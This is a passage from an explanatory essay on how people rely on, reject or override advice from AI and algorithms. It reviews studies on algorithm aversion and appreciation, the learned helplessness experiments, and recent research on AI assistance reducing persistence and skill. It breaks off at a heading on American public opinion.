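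Studies in which the AI is often wrong exaggerate how often people get bad advice, but they may also make people look more careful than they are. Someone who has received hundreds of good answers has less reason to check the next one. Suppose a chatbot is wrong half the time and people follow 80% of its wrong answers. For every 100 answers they receive, they will act on 40 wrong ones. If a better chatbot is wrong only twice in 100 answers and people always follow it, they will act on two. They are more passive with the better chatbot but make far fewer mistakes, so the share of wrong answers people follow is, on its own, a poor measure of how much harm passive acceptance does.

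Planted errors also tend to be easier to catch than a strong model's own mistakes. An experimenter has to choose errors that participants could recognize, or the experiment would only measure ignorance. A strong model's remaining mistakes are more likely to be on matters its users know little about. People may follow nearly all of those mistakes, but they couldn't have caught many of them by thinking harder.

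The setting also matters. People who find a chatbot inside a university questionnaire may assume that the researchers think it works. They also lose almost nothing by being wrong, whereas a doctor who misdiagnoses a real patient may cause serious harm. None of these experiments followed people for months, so they can't show whether people grow warier once the novelty wears off, which is what those who predict resistance expect.

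Evidence from real patients suggests that people also follow wrong advice outside the laboratory, though perhaps less often. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious disease medicine, mentions a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that a computer had wrongly read as showing an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases and caught it in the rest. Patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of the cases. Nobody had planted the errors, but the clinicians had the recordings and knew how to read them, unlike a patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain.

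After a real disaster, investigators seldom know what people would have decided without the machine, so over-reliance is much easier to allege than to prove. In the 2026 war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. In November, Newsweek described press reports that cited US officials and blamed the strike on over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the US military strike targets in that war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

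## When people reject or override algorithms

In many experiments, people reject good advice from algorithms, so they don't always defer to machines. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs at least as well. It leads to under-reliance, in which people reject correct output. In much of this research, the algorithm is a formula that combines a handful of facts rather than AI in the modern sense.

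### Losing faith after a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In the first of five studies, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and used real applications to predict how well students had done at a business school. One group practiced on 15 students and saw how accurate their own forecasts were. A second group saw how accurate a statistical model's forecasts were, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all of the next ten students.

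The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies, but people who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had seen it do better than the human, although in one of the smaller studies the difference for that group could have been due to chance.

In the largest study, 1,036 people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Their forecasts were off by about eight places on average, and the model's by about four. *Reproducing the original findings* reruns the analysis on the original data, gets the same results, and shows what people chose.

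| What people had seen | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Only their own results | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| Only the model's results | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both sets of results | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Overall, 57% of people who hadn't seen the model's results chose it, compared with 43% of those who had, so seeing the model err put people off. The study is weak evidence that people dislike algorithms in general, though other researchers have often cited it as evidence of this.

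Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. People who had seen no results expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got about six. They also expected to get 17 right themselves, but people got about two. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's results lowered confidence in the person in only one. Across seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that another reason is that people often assume an algorithm, unlike a person, can't learn from its mistakes. That assumption is reasonable for a formula nobody updates, but less so for a chatbot whose maker regularly replaces its underlying model.

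Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see. Algorithm aversion therefore offers limited protection against bad advice from chatbots, since people often never learn that the advice was bad.

### Giving an algorithm's advice more weight

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference in people who had not seen the algorithm err. In most of their experiments, people made an estimate, received advice and then made a final estimate. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

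Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their first guess towards the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. In one experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph and then received advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then changed the guess to 152 would have moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, a weight of 0.45.

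That was the average when Logg and colleagues said the advice came from an algorithm. When they said the same advice came from other people, the average was 0.30, as if the person had moved from 143 to 149. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's estimates. This tendency to give advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm is called algorithm appreciation.

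People also gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to human advice when they predicted songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result on attraction. On average, the researchers expected people to favor the human advice.

On average, these people moved less than halfway towards the algorithm's advice, so they did not accept it passively. In another experiment, participants knew that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people, so they should have replaced their own guesses with its answer, but on average they moved only 34% of the way towards it. People discount human advice too. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which combines 129 datasets, found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's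 description suggested low quality and 48% when it suggested high quality.

The average weight people give to advice doesn't show how many of them accept it passively. If 45 people in 100 copied the advice and the other 55 ignored it, the average would be 0.45. It would also be 0.45 if all 100 considered the advice and moved 45% of the way toward it.

Logg and colleagues also repeated the airline task without showing participants the model's past results. 88% chose the model over another participant's estimate, and 66% chose it over their own. Some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own opinion, which people would probably also prefer to a stranger's.

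### Professionals who overrule machines

That attachment seems to be stronger in experts. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 national security professionals, most of whom worked for the US government. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. *Advice taking in medical decision making* (Kostopoulou, 2026) describes a similar pattern among clinicians, who often prefer their own judgment to statistical algorithms.

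Sometimes, though, professionals are right to overrule a machine. Studies of radiologists, child-welfare workers and judges came to different conclusions about whether it helped.

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, whereas information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, which made their decisions worse than they could have been. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same image. Yet the radiologists in the mammogram experiment often followed wrong suggestions, so people in the same profession can rely on AI too much in one setting and too little in another.

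*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some wrong scores. Workers were more likely to override the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. But the researchers identified the wrong scores by recalculating them, so they couldn't tell whether each override was best for the child.

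The results for judges are harder to interpret. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studied judges in Virginia who received scores predicting whether people convicted of felonies would reoffend. The judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, though they appeared to use the scores less over time. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, partly because judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, who often had high scores. If the only aim was to prevent crime, those overrides probably made decisions worse. But many judges consider young people less culpable, and the scores don't measure culpability.

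### The price of overriding

Suppose software recommends whether to pay each of 100 insurance claims, and 90 of its recommendations are right. A clerk reviews the claims and overrides the software 20 times, correcting eight of its ten errors but reversing 12 correct recommendations. That leaves 90 + 8 − 12, or 86, correct decisions. The clerk's record would look impressive to a manager who reviewed only the software's errors, but accepting every recommendation without review would have produced four more correct decisions.

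The clerk's overrides could still be worthwhile if some mistakes matter more than others. The clerk corrects 8 errors and introduces 12, so the overrides break even if each corrected error would have done 1.5 times as much harm as each introduced one. Overriding the software could therefore make sense if its typical mistake was refusing to pay for urgent surgery and the clerk's was paying twice for a pair of glasses.

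How useful the clerk is also depends on how good the software is. This clerk overrides 80% of wrong answers and about 13% of right ones. The table shows what would happen if the clerk kept to those rates with worse or better software.

| Software alone | Errors the clerk corrects | Right answers the clerk spoils | Final number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 right | 32 | 8 | 84 |
| 90 right | 8 | 12 | 86 |
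| 98 right | About 2 | About 13 | About 87 |

The clerk's overrides add 24 correct decisions with the worst software and lose about 11 with the best. An experienced clerk who learned the job with bad software might therefore have good reason to be proud of overriding it, even though the same habit does harm with better software.

Overriding less often could help. If the clerk working with the 90% software overrode it only in the five clearest cases and was right in four of them, the final score would be 93. The clerk would correct half as many errors as before, yet do better than the software alone. In practice, Peh and colleagues note, people working with AI usually do better than people working alone, but often do worse than the better of the two, person or AI, would have done alone.

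### Why the findings conflict

The best-known studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly among people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes, which the people in Logg and colleagues' experiments had not. People who had not yet seen the algorithm's results were generally willing to use it in both sets of studies.

If seeing errors makes people averse to an algorithm, those who stop checking its answers may never become averse. Biswas (2026) simulated this in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*. The simulated users learn how good the AI is only when they verify its answers, and otherwise form an overly favorable impression of it. In one set of simulations, Biswas also made unverified use more attractive to users who saw others doing it, and a measure of over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. The simulation used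 no data from real people, so it shows only that these assumptions could be enough to produce widespread over-reliance.

How people respond to an algorithm also depends on whether they can judge each piece of its advice separately. Dietvorst and colleagues made people commit to one forecaster in advance, so anyone who distrusted some of the model's forecasts had to accept or reject them all. Someone who receives advice one piece at a time can be more selective. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers when they had money at stake and got feedback on each answer, but they did not reject more of its right ones. A person might therefore refuse to let a chatbot manage their savings but still take its suggestion about a particular fund.

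*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports that people are also more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output, even slightly. Allowing only small changes could be a simple way to reduce under-reliance, since small changes can't make a good forecast much worse. But a company could use the same method to get people to accept a bad forecast. Customers who can adjust it by 2% may feel in charge even though the software has made nearly all of the decision.

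Many people don't want algorithms to handle personal matters. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) combines 163 studies with about 82,000 participants and concludes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. When both conditions hold, people favor AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they favor humans by an average of 0.50. If responses follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.50 means that a randomly chosen response to a human is more favorable than a randomly chosen response to AI about 64% of the time.

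According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favor AI for detecting fraud or sorting large datasets, and to resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Jackson Lu, who worked on the analysis, says people want a recruiter or doctor who can see them as distinct from everyone else. Psychologists call the fear of not being seen this way "uniqueness neglect", and *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth* (2026) cites earlier research that identifies it as a cause of resistance to medical AI. More accurate systems won't necessarily overcome this fear, because a patient may accept that a system is right more often than doctors are and still worry about being an exception.

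Moral concerns may add to the resistance. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), ethical worries increase aversion, particularly when automated advice affects high-risk decisions. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) reviewed 440 experimental results in *Not all AI is created equal* and found that aversion varied by subject. It was 0.45 standard deviations in law and public safety and 0.40 in social welfare, but only 0.12 in operations and management, according to the accompanying *Descriptive Statistics*.

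Aversion to algorithms depends on both the expertise of the person deciding and the expertise of the human alternative. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) cites research finding that experts are often more averse to algorithms in their own field. Laypeople seem to prefer a human mainly when the human is an expert. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, aversion averaged 0.27 standard deviations when the alternative was an expert and almost exactly zero when it wasn't. This helps explain the algorithm appreciation that Logg and colleagues found, because their human advisers were mostly ordinary participants.

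Some of these preferences appear only when people have something at stake. *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, the American Marketing Association's summary of another meta-analysis, reports that people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated AI advice about as highly when they only had to judge its quality. This preference was also weaker when the decision felt remote from their own lives. Someone may therefore praise a health plan that an AI system wrote for an imaginary patient but still want a doctor to write theirs.

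### Whether aversion has faded

Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion to algorithms has weakened. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations across two decades of experiments, but was 0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in those from 2020 onwards.

Language models can't explain most of that decline, because the most recent studies in the review were published in 2023 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. The decline was also uneven. In the latest period, people judged AI about as competent as humans, but their behavioral responses still favored humans by 0.19 standard deviations. People may come to see AI as competent before they are willing to act on its advice.

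Results also vary widely around the average. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, a new study could plausibly find anything from aversion of 1.20 standard deviations to appreciation of 0.78. Only 21 of the 440 results came from field settings, so the review offers little evidence about how people treat AI outside experiments. The two large meta-analyses also have conflicting findings on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion to them, based on only 13 results, while *AI aversion or appreciation* found that people appreciate physical robots more than intangible algorithms.

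More recent evidence, though limited, suggests that aversion hasn't disappeared. *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism* (Peng, Sun and Feng, 2026) combined 46 experiments from 2019 to 2025 and found that travelers still preferred human providers overall. Here, too, people could be neutral about AI when evaluating it but still avoid it when choosing. Tourism may be a hard test for AI because some guests are paying for human attention.

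People at work seem cautious as well. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 134 industrial decision-makers use either a language-model assistant or an ordinary dashboard of charts. The assistant reduced their mental workload, especially on simpler tasks, but they did not prefer it as the only basis for later decisions. This was a stated intention, and behavior can differ greatly from intentions, as it did for the pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning.

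Familiarity may further weaken aversion to algorithms. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) asked 594 people to judge a college admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm had failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. Some read that human officers had been the usual method for the past ten years, and others that algorithms had.

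When humans were the usual method, people rated the seriousness of the algorithm's mistakes and their own concern at an average of 5.01 out of 6, compared with 4.23 for a human's identical mistakes. When algorithms were the usual method, the ratings were 4.91 and 4.60, so the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31. Across this study and a second one, making algorithms the usual method had an even stronger effect on which decision-maker people recommended for the future. In some cases it turned them against the humans who had erred.

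If people outside experiments are also more forgiving of an algorithm when it is the usual method, they will become more forgiving of AI as schools, banks and employers adopt it, whether or not it makes fewer mistakes. In the admissions experiment, the algorithm missed just as many students when it was the usual method as when it wasn't.

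## Whether passivity towards AI is learned helplessness

Growing used to AI may also change what people think of their own abilities. Daniel Rasmus, a former Microsoft director who runs the analysis firm Serious Insights, expects AI to blend into ordinary software, suggesting, summarizing and drafting until people treat it as the default source of truth. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report, he urges people to resist "learned helplessness and the quiet shame spiral of 'the machine knows better,'" especially in office work.

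Rasmus contrasts people with learned helplessness, who think nothing they do will make a difference, with people who think the machine knows better and so believe that at least one thing they can do, asking it, works very well. Both groups may stop using their own judgment, but they need different kinds of help. Psychologists have studied learned helplessness for nearly sixty years.

### Dogs that stopped trying

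According to *From helplessness to controllability*, the idea of learned helplessness began when two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania noticed by accident that dogs shocked in one place later failed to learn an easy escape in another. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested whether the cause was the shocks themselves or the dogs' lack of control over them.

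Researchers strapped 16 dogs into harnesses and gave each dog 64 shocks. Eight of the dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The other eight received shocks of the same length, but their panels did nothing. A third group of eight received no shocks. A day later, each dog went into a box divided by a barrier. The lights dimmed ten seconds before a shock began. The dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier before it began, or end it by jumping afterward.

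The dogs whose panels had done nothing failed to escape on an average of 7.25 out of ten trials, compared with 2.63 for dogs whose panels had worked and 2.25 for dogs that had received no shocks. Six of the eight dogs without control failed at least nine times, and when Seligman and Maier retested those six a week later, five failed every time. Both shocked groups had received the same amount of shock, so the difference between them had to come from control.

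In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to jump the barrier before they received any shocks they couldn't stop. When they returned to the box after those shocks, they escaped about as well as dogs that had never received them. Another nine dogs first spent time in the box while jumping had no effect, and this did not protect them, so being familiar with the box didn't help unless the dog had also learned that jumping worked.

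*Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reviewed results for about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shocks. When escape later became possible, around 100 never learned to do it, while the other third escaped normally. The helpless dogs were physically able to jump the barrier. If someone opened a door on the far side at the end of a session, a dog that had endured shock after shock would often jump across to get out. Some also jumped during a trial and ended the shock, but endured it again on the next trial, so one success wasn't enough to teach them that jumping worked.

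The review also defines control precisely. An outcome is uncontrollable if it is equally likely whatever the animal or person does:

P(outcome | act) = P(outcome | no act), for every possible act

People can therefore fail often and still have some control. Suppose a job applicant gets an interview from 2% of her standard letters and 6% of the letters she tailors to the employer. Tailoring triples her chances, so she has some control, even though 94% of tailored letters fail. But if she sends 20 tailored letters, she has a 29% chance of getting no interviews at all, and she could easily conclude that tailoring is useless.

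### Why people give up

Hiroto repeated the dog experiment with college students in 1974, using loud noise instead of shocks. One group could stop the noise by pressing a button four times, a second could not stop it, and a third heard no noise. Then everyone sat at a device that stopped the noise if they moved a hand from one side to the other. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) report that students who had heard the inescapable noise "tended to sit and take the noise", while the others readily escaped it.

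Hiroto also told half of each group that success with the device depended on skill, and the other half that it depended on chance. People told it was chance tended to do worse in all three groups. Being told that their efforts wouldn't matter made people more passive even without the bad experience. If this holds outside the laboratory, confident predictions that nobody can resist AI might discourage people from trying.

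In another experiment from the 1976 review, students repeatedly sorted cards against the clock and estimated their chances of success on the next round. Those who had heard inescapable noise barely changed their estimates after they succeeded or failed, as if the results didn't depend on what they did. Students also solved anagrams that were all scrambled in the same order. Those who had heard inescapable noise needed about seven correct answers in a row to notice the pattern, roughly twice as many as other students. So helplessness can make people slower to learn from success, as well as less willing to try.

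The original theory didn't explain why people respond so differently to the same failure. *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) argued that their response depends on how they explain the failure to themselves. In one example, a father does everything he can for a child with incurable leukemia and concludes that nobody could save the child. The paper calls this universal helplessness. In the other, a student hires tutors, studies endlessly and still fails, and he concludes that he is stupid and that other people would have passed. The paper calls this personal helplessness. Both the father and the student give up, but the student also thinks less of himself.

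How a person explains a failure also affects how long helplessness lasts and how far it spreads. An employee whose report comes back covered in an AI system's corrections might think "I was tired that day", "I'm bad at reports" or "I'm bad at thinking". Only someone who reaches the last conclusion is likely to give up on other kinds of work too.

*Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976) describes an experiment that supports part of this account. Depressed students did poorly on anagrams after working on unsolvable problems, but they did much better if they blamed the difficulty of the problems rather than their own incompetence. The experiment suggests that failure makes people helpless when it makes them believe they are less competent.

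The shame Rasmus describes resembles personal helplessness, but imperfectly. Abramson and colleagues thought people judge themselves against their peers, so a schoolchild loses no self-respect by failing at problems only professional mathematicians can solve. An accountant who knows that every accountant is slower than the software may feel no shame. She is more likely to feel it if her colleagues seem to manage without the software, or get much better results from it than she does.

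Abramson and colleagues also quote the psychologist Albert Bandura on why the cause of giving up matters. People who stop trying because they think they can't do what the situation requires need to build their abilities. Others know they could do it but expect it to achieve nothing, so their surroundings have to change. A writing course may help someone who thinks she writes badly, but it won't help a courier whose well-written complaints go unanswered.

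### The theory turned around

In 2016 Maier and Seligman concluded that their theory of learned helplessness was backwards. They now think that passivity is an unlearned response to prolonged bad experiences, and that animals learn that they have control. They had originally thought that animals start out expecting to have control and learn that they are helpless.

*From helplessness to controllability*, which they wrote with Michael Baratta in 2023, explains the change using research on rats. A long series of shocks strongly activates a group of serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem, which makes the rat fearful and passive. If the rat can end each shock by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells. Drugs that activate the cells make a rat passive even without shocks. Experience of control also changes how the prefrontal cortex responds to later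 shocks, which helps explain why early success protected the dogs.

The newer theory explains a result that was a problem for the old one. Dogs first tested two days or more after a single session of inescapable shock behaved normally. It would be surprising for them to forget so soon that action was futile, but the result makes sense if the shocks caused a temporary change in the brain. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* (2021) objects that the evidence is not strong enough to rule out that animals also learn to be helpless.

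On the original theory, AI would have to teach people that their actions don't matter to make them passive, while on the newer one it might only have to deprive them of chances to discover that their actions do matter. A child who has never struggled through a page of fractions and succeeded may have no reason to expect that struggling will work. But the newer theory explains passivity after prolonged stress, so it doesn't fit ordinary use of a helpful chatbot well.

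### Three requirements

The original theory is still the best guide to what people mean when they apply the term to AI. To show that AI causes learned helplessness, a study must establish that people faced outcomes they couldn't control, came to believe as a result that acting was useless, and then failed to act in a new situation where acting would have worked. None of the studies below shows all three.

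In most uses of a chatbot, people can control the outcome. Someone gets a cover letter from a chatbot only if they ask for one, so it gives them more control over whether they have a letter. AI that offers help whether or not anyone wants it, as in the background software Rasmus describes, fits learned helplessness slightly better. It resembles an experiment in Maier and Seligman's review, in which pigeons that received food whatever they did were later slower to learn to peck a key for it. Critics thought the birds were slower because they had learned to stand by the feeder, but another researcher changed the task to meet this objection and got similar results. Even so, an email program that offers to finish a sentence is very different from a feeder that gives pigeons free grain.

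Several studies of students measure only the belief that effort won't lead to success, without testing whether students stop trying. *Too much ChatGPT*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes a three-wave survey that, unusually, measured learned helplessness by name. In the last wave, students reported their grades and how strongly they held this belief. The study linked heavier reliance on AI to lower grades and motivation. But using AI isn't the kind of uncontrollable outcome that produces learned helplessness, and the researchers didn't give students a new task to see whether they would try. Students who turned to ChatGPT because they already felt helpless could also have given the same answers as students whom ChatGPT had made helpless.

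Hui Zhao and Huijuan Gu studied what they call thoughtless use, in which students adopt AI's answers without reflection. According to PsyPost's *How the thoughtless use of artificial intelligence harms college students*, students with this habit believed less in their own abilities and were less motivated to learn. The research in PsyPost's *How leaning too heavily on artificial intelligence fuels student burnout* suggests this may be because students credit the software with their successes, so they miss the confidence that comes from mastering something hard. The researchers think pressure at school drives students to depend on AI. Some of that pressure may be beyond a student's control, which brings the study a little closer to the original theory of learned helplessness. But these findings are also statistical associations, and doubting one's ability isn't the same as refusing to try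 when trying would work.

An MIT experiment found increasing passivity without clear signs of helplessness. Participants used AI to help them judge whether news was accurate, and the researchers classed a fifth of them as "Dependency Developers", who gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. MIT News' *Consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports that about a quarter of all participants felt they were improving at the task when they were getting worse. Overestimating one's progress is different from learned helplessness, in which people believe their efforts are useless.

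Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments also count against helplessness as a general explanation. Money and immediate feedback made people reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers, and someone convinced that effort was pointless should have responded much less.

Workers managed by algorithms would be a better group to study, though none of these studies covers them. Suppose a delivery company randomly divides new couriers into three groups. Couriers in the first group can get better jobs from their app by reporting mistakes in its maps. Those in the second make the same kinds of report and receive jobs of the same quality as the first group, but their reports have no effect. Those in the third have no way to report anything. Later, everyone moves to an app where every report has an effect. If the second group then reports fewer mistakes than both other groups, and its members say they expect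 reporting to be useless, that would be good evidence of learned helplessness. If all three groups report equally, couriers who stayed silent on the old app were probably responding sensibly to the fact that their reports had no effect. Calvin Alexander, the Louisiana prisoner, doesn't meet the third requirement either, since as far as anyone could tell he had no effective way to object.

### Giving up when the help disappears

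*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence about inaction. It reports three experiments in which people practiced with or without an AI assistant and then worked alone. In the first, Americans recruited online solved 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

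The second experiment used a better design with more people, and the third tested reading comprehension. The table shows the results for the final three problems in each experiment. The last column is the total minus the solved and skipped problems.

| Experiment | Practice | Solved | Skipped | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 305 people | With AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| | Without AI | 74% | 11% | 15% |
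| Fractions, 585 people | With AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| | Without AI | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| Reading, 168 people | With AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
| | Without AI | 89% | 1% | 10% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. Skipped problems account for about half of each gap and wrong answers for the rest, so giving up is only part of the explanation. People who copied answers had also missed the practice that the others got, and Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because practice improves performance.

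The evidence on skipping is less consistent than the paper's title suggests. The largest gap comes from the first experiment, in which Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three practice problems. AI users could pass that test by copying. The researchers dropped 43 of 163 people who had worked alone and only six of 191 who had AI, so more weak students probably remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions beforehand. The gap in skipping shrank to three percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The reading experiment found a clearer difference, but it is based on about 20 skipped problems in one group and two or three in the other.

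How people used the assistant seemed to matter in the second experiment. Of those who had it, 61% said they mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like people who had no assistant. But people chose how to use the assistant. The 37 people who had it but said they never used it solved 89% of the problems, while people who never had it solved 77%, although both groups had worked alone. That suggests the people who ignored the assistant were more able or motivated to begin with, even though the easy test beforehand hadn't found a clear difference.

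These experiments come closest to meeting the third requirement, since people skipped problems they might well have solved. But the participants had never faced an uncontrollable outcome, because the assistant answered whenever they asked. Liu and colleagues also didn't measure whether people thought trying was useless. Pay was fixed and skipping carried no penalty, so someone could reasonably have thought they could solve a problem but not cared to.

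Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that a machine that answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels more laborious and each use of AI makes the next more tempting. This is a version of the argument from effort, and it doesn't require anyone to feel helpless. The second is that people who rarely struggle with a problem never find out what they can do. This fits the newer theory, in which an animal has to learn that it has control.

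*AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, an article from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that in the reading experiment, AI gave people no advantage while they had it, yet they still did worse afterwards. So they can't simply have been discouraged by a sudden drop from unusually high scores.

To separate the effect of lacking control from the effect of getting help, researchers would need a group like the dogs whose panels didn't stop the shocks. One group would choose when to see the AI's answers, a second would get the same answers at the same moments without a choice, and a third would work alone. Comparing AI users only with people who had no AI is like comparing shocked dogs only with unshocked ones. The experiments also lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day.

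### Losing practice

Other studies have found longer-lasting effects, but mostly on what people can do rather than whether they try. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some high school students a standard chatbot for math practice and others a version built as a tutor. Qadir and Mumtaz report that students with AI did better during practice than students who never had it, but 17% worse on an exam without it. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, students with the standard chatbot copied its answers, including wrong ones, without fully understanding them. The tutor made students attempt the problems and ask for help, which reduced the harm.

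Students with the standard chatbot also overestimated how much they had learned. This doesn't fit learned helplessness, because a student who feels helpless should expect to fail the exam. These students needed an accurate test of what they knew more than encouragement.

The effects of missed practice can last for weeks. In *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, Barcaui randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, and the ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. They had probably learned less in the first place, so the result doesn't show that AI eroded knowledge they already had.

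Colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer, is a better example of a skill people had before AI arrived. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study at several medical centers of whether doctors became less skilled at it after exposure to AI. Because the doctors had detected growths without AI before, a later decline in their unaided work could mean they had lost a skill, not just failed to acquire one. But the researchers didn't assign AI at random, and Liu and colleagues count the study as correlational evidence. Changes in patients or workload could also affect how many growths doctors find. Even doctors who miss more growths may be trying as hard as before.

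AI tutoring has helped students in one study and hurt them in another. In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported a randomized trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers led students through eight weeks with the company's Gemini tutor. Math scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained the most. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, published that October, covered 30 instructors at a US university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

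Having a teacher in charge may explain part of the difference, because a teacher can notice when students are only collecting answers. But the trials also differed in country, age group and probably the other help students had, so comparing them can't establish the reason. Together, the results make it unlikely that AI assistance always leaves people less capable. Neither result shows whether students gave up sooner or persisted longer without the tutor.

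Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a simple way to detect lost skill. They would test people without AI from time to time and calculate how fast their scores change:

Drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between tests

A translator who scores 80 on a test without AI in January and 74 in July is losing one point a month, even if her work with AI keeps improving. A falling score could also mean that she no longer tries on tests she considers pointless, so an employer should make sure she has a reason to do well. Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only in a computer simulation.

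### Telling the causes apart

Besides attention drifting away from a reliable machine, passivity towards AI has at least four causes that are easier to find in the evidence than learned helplessness. People may save effort, trust a machine more than its record justifies, resign themselves to an institution that won't listen, or lose the skill they would need to act. Bandura's distinction applies to the last two. Practice can restore a lost skill, but it won't help resigned people unless the institution starts to respond. One cause can also lead to another. A pastor who saves effort by letting a chatbot draft sermons may later find it hard to write one alone.

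Someone with true learned helplessness would be able to do the task, have a good reason to do it, know the machine was wrong and have an effective way to object, but still do nothing. One success might not end the helplessness, since some of the dogs escaped once and then went back to enduring shocks. An employer or teacher could look for the signs in the table before concluding that someone has learned helplessness.

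| Cause | How to recognize it | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved effort | The person does well alone as soon as the result matters to them | Something at stake, or a quicker way to check or do the work |
| Misplaced trust | The person follows the machine even when the result matters, but becomes more selective after seeing its errors | Prompt feedback on which answers were wrong |
| Resignation | The person knows what is wrong and how to object, but expects no response | An institution that visibly changes its decisions when people object |
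| Lost skill | The person tries hard without AI and does worse than before | Regular practice without AI, or with hints in place of answers |

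## Whether public unease turns into refusal

People who are resigned to what a machine does often don't complain, so a count of complaints alone would make them seem to approve. Polls can pick up their dislike, and other records show what people do about it. People's options depend on the situation. Someone who is uneasy about a chatbot can stop using it, but someone whose insurer has refused to pay for an operation has to appeal, find the money or go without.

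### What Americans say about AI

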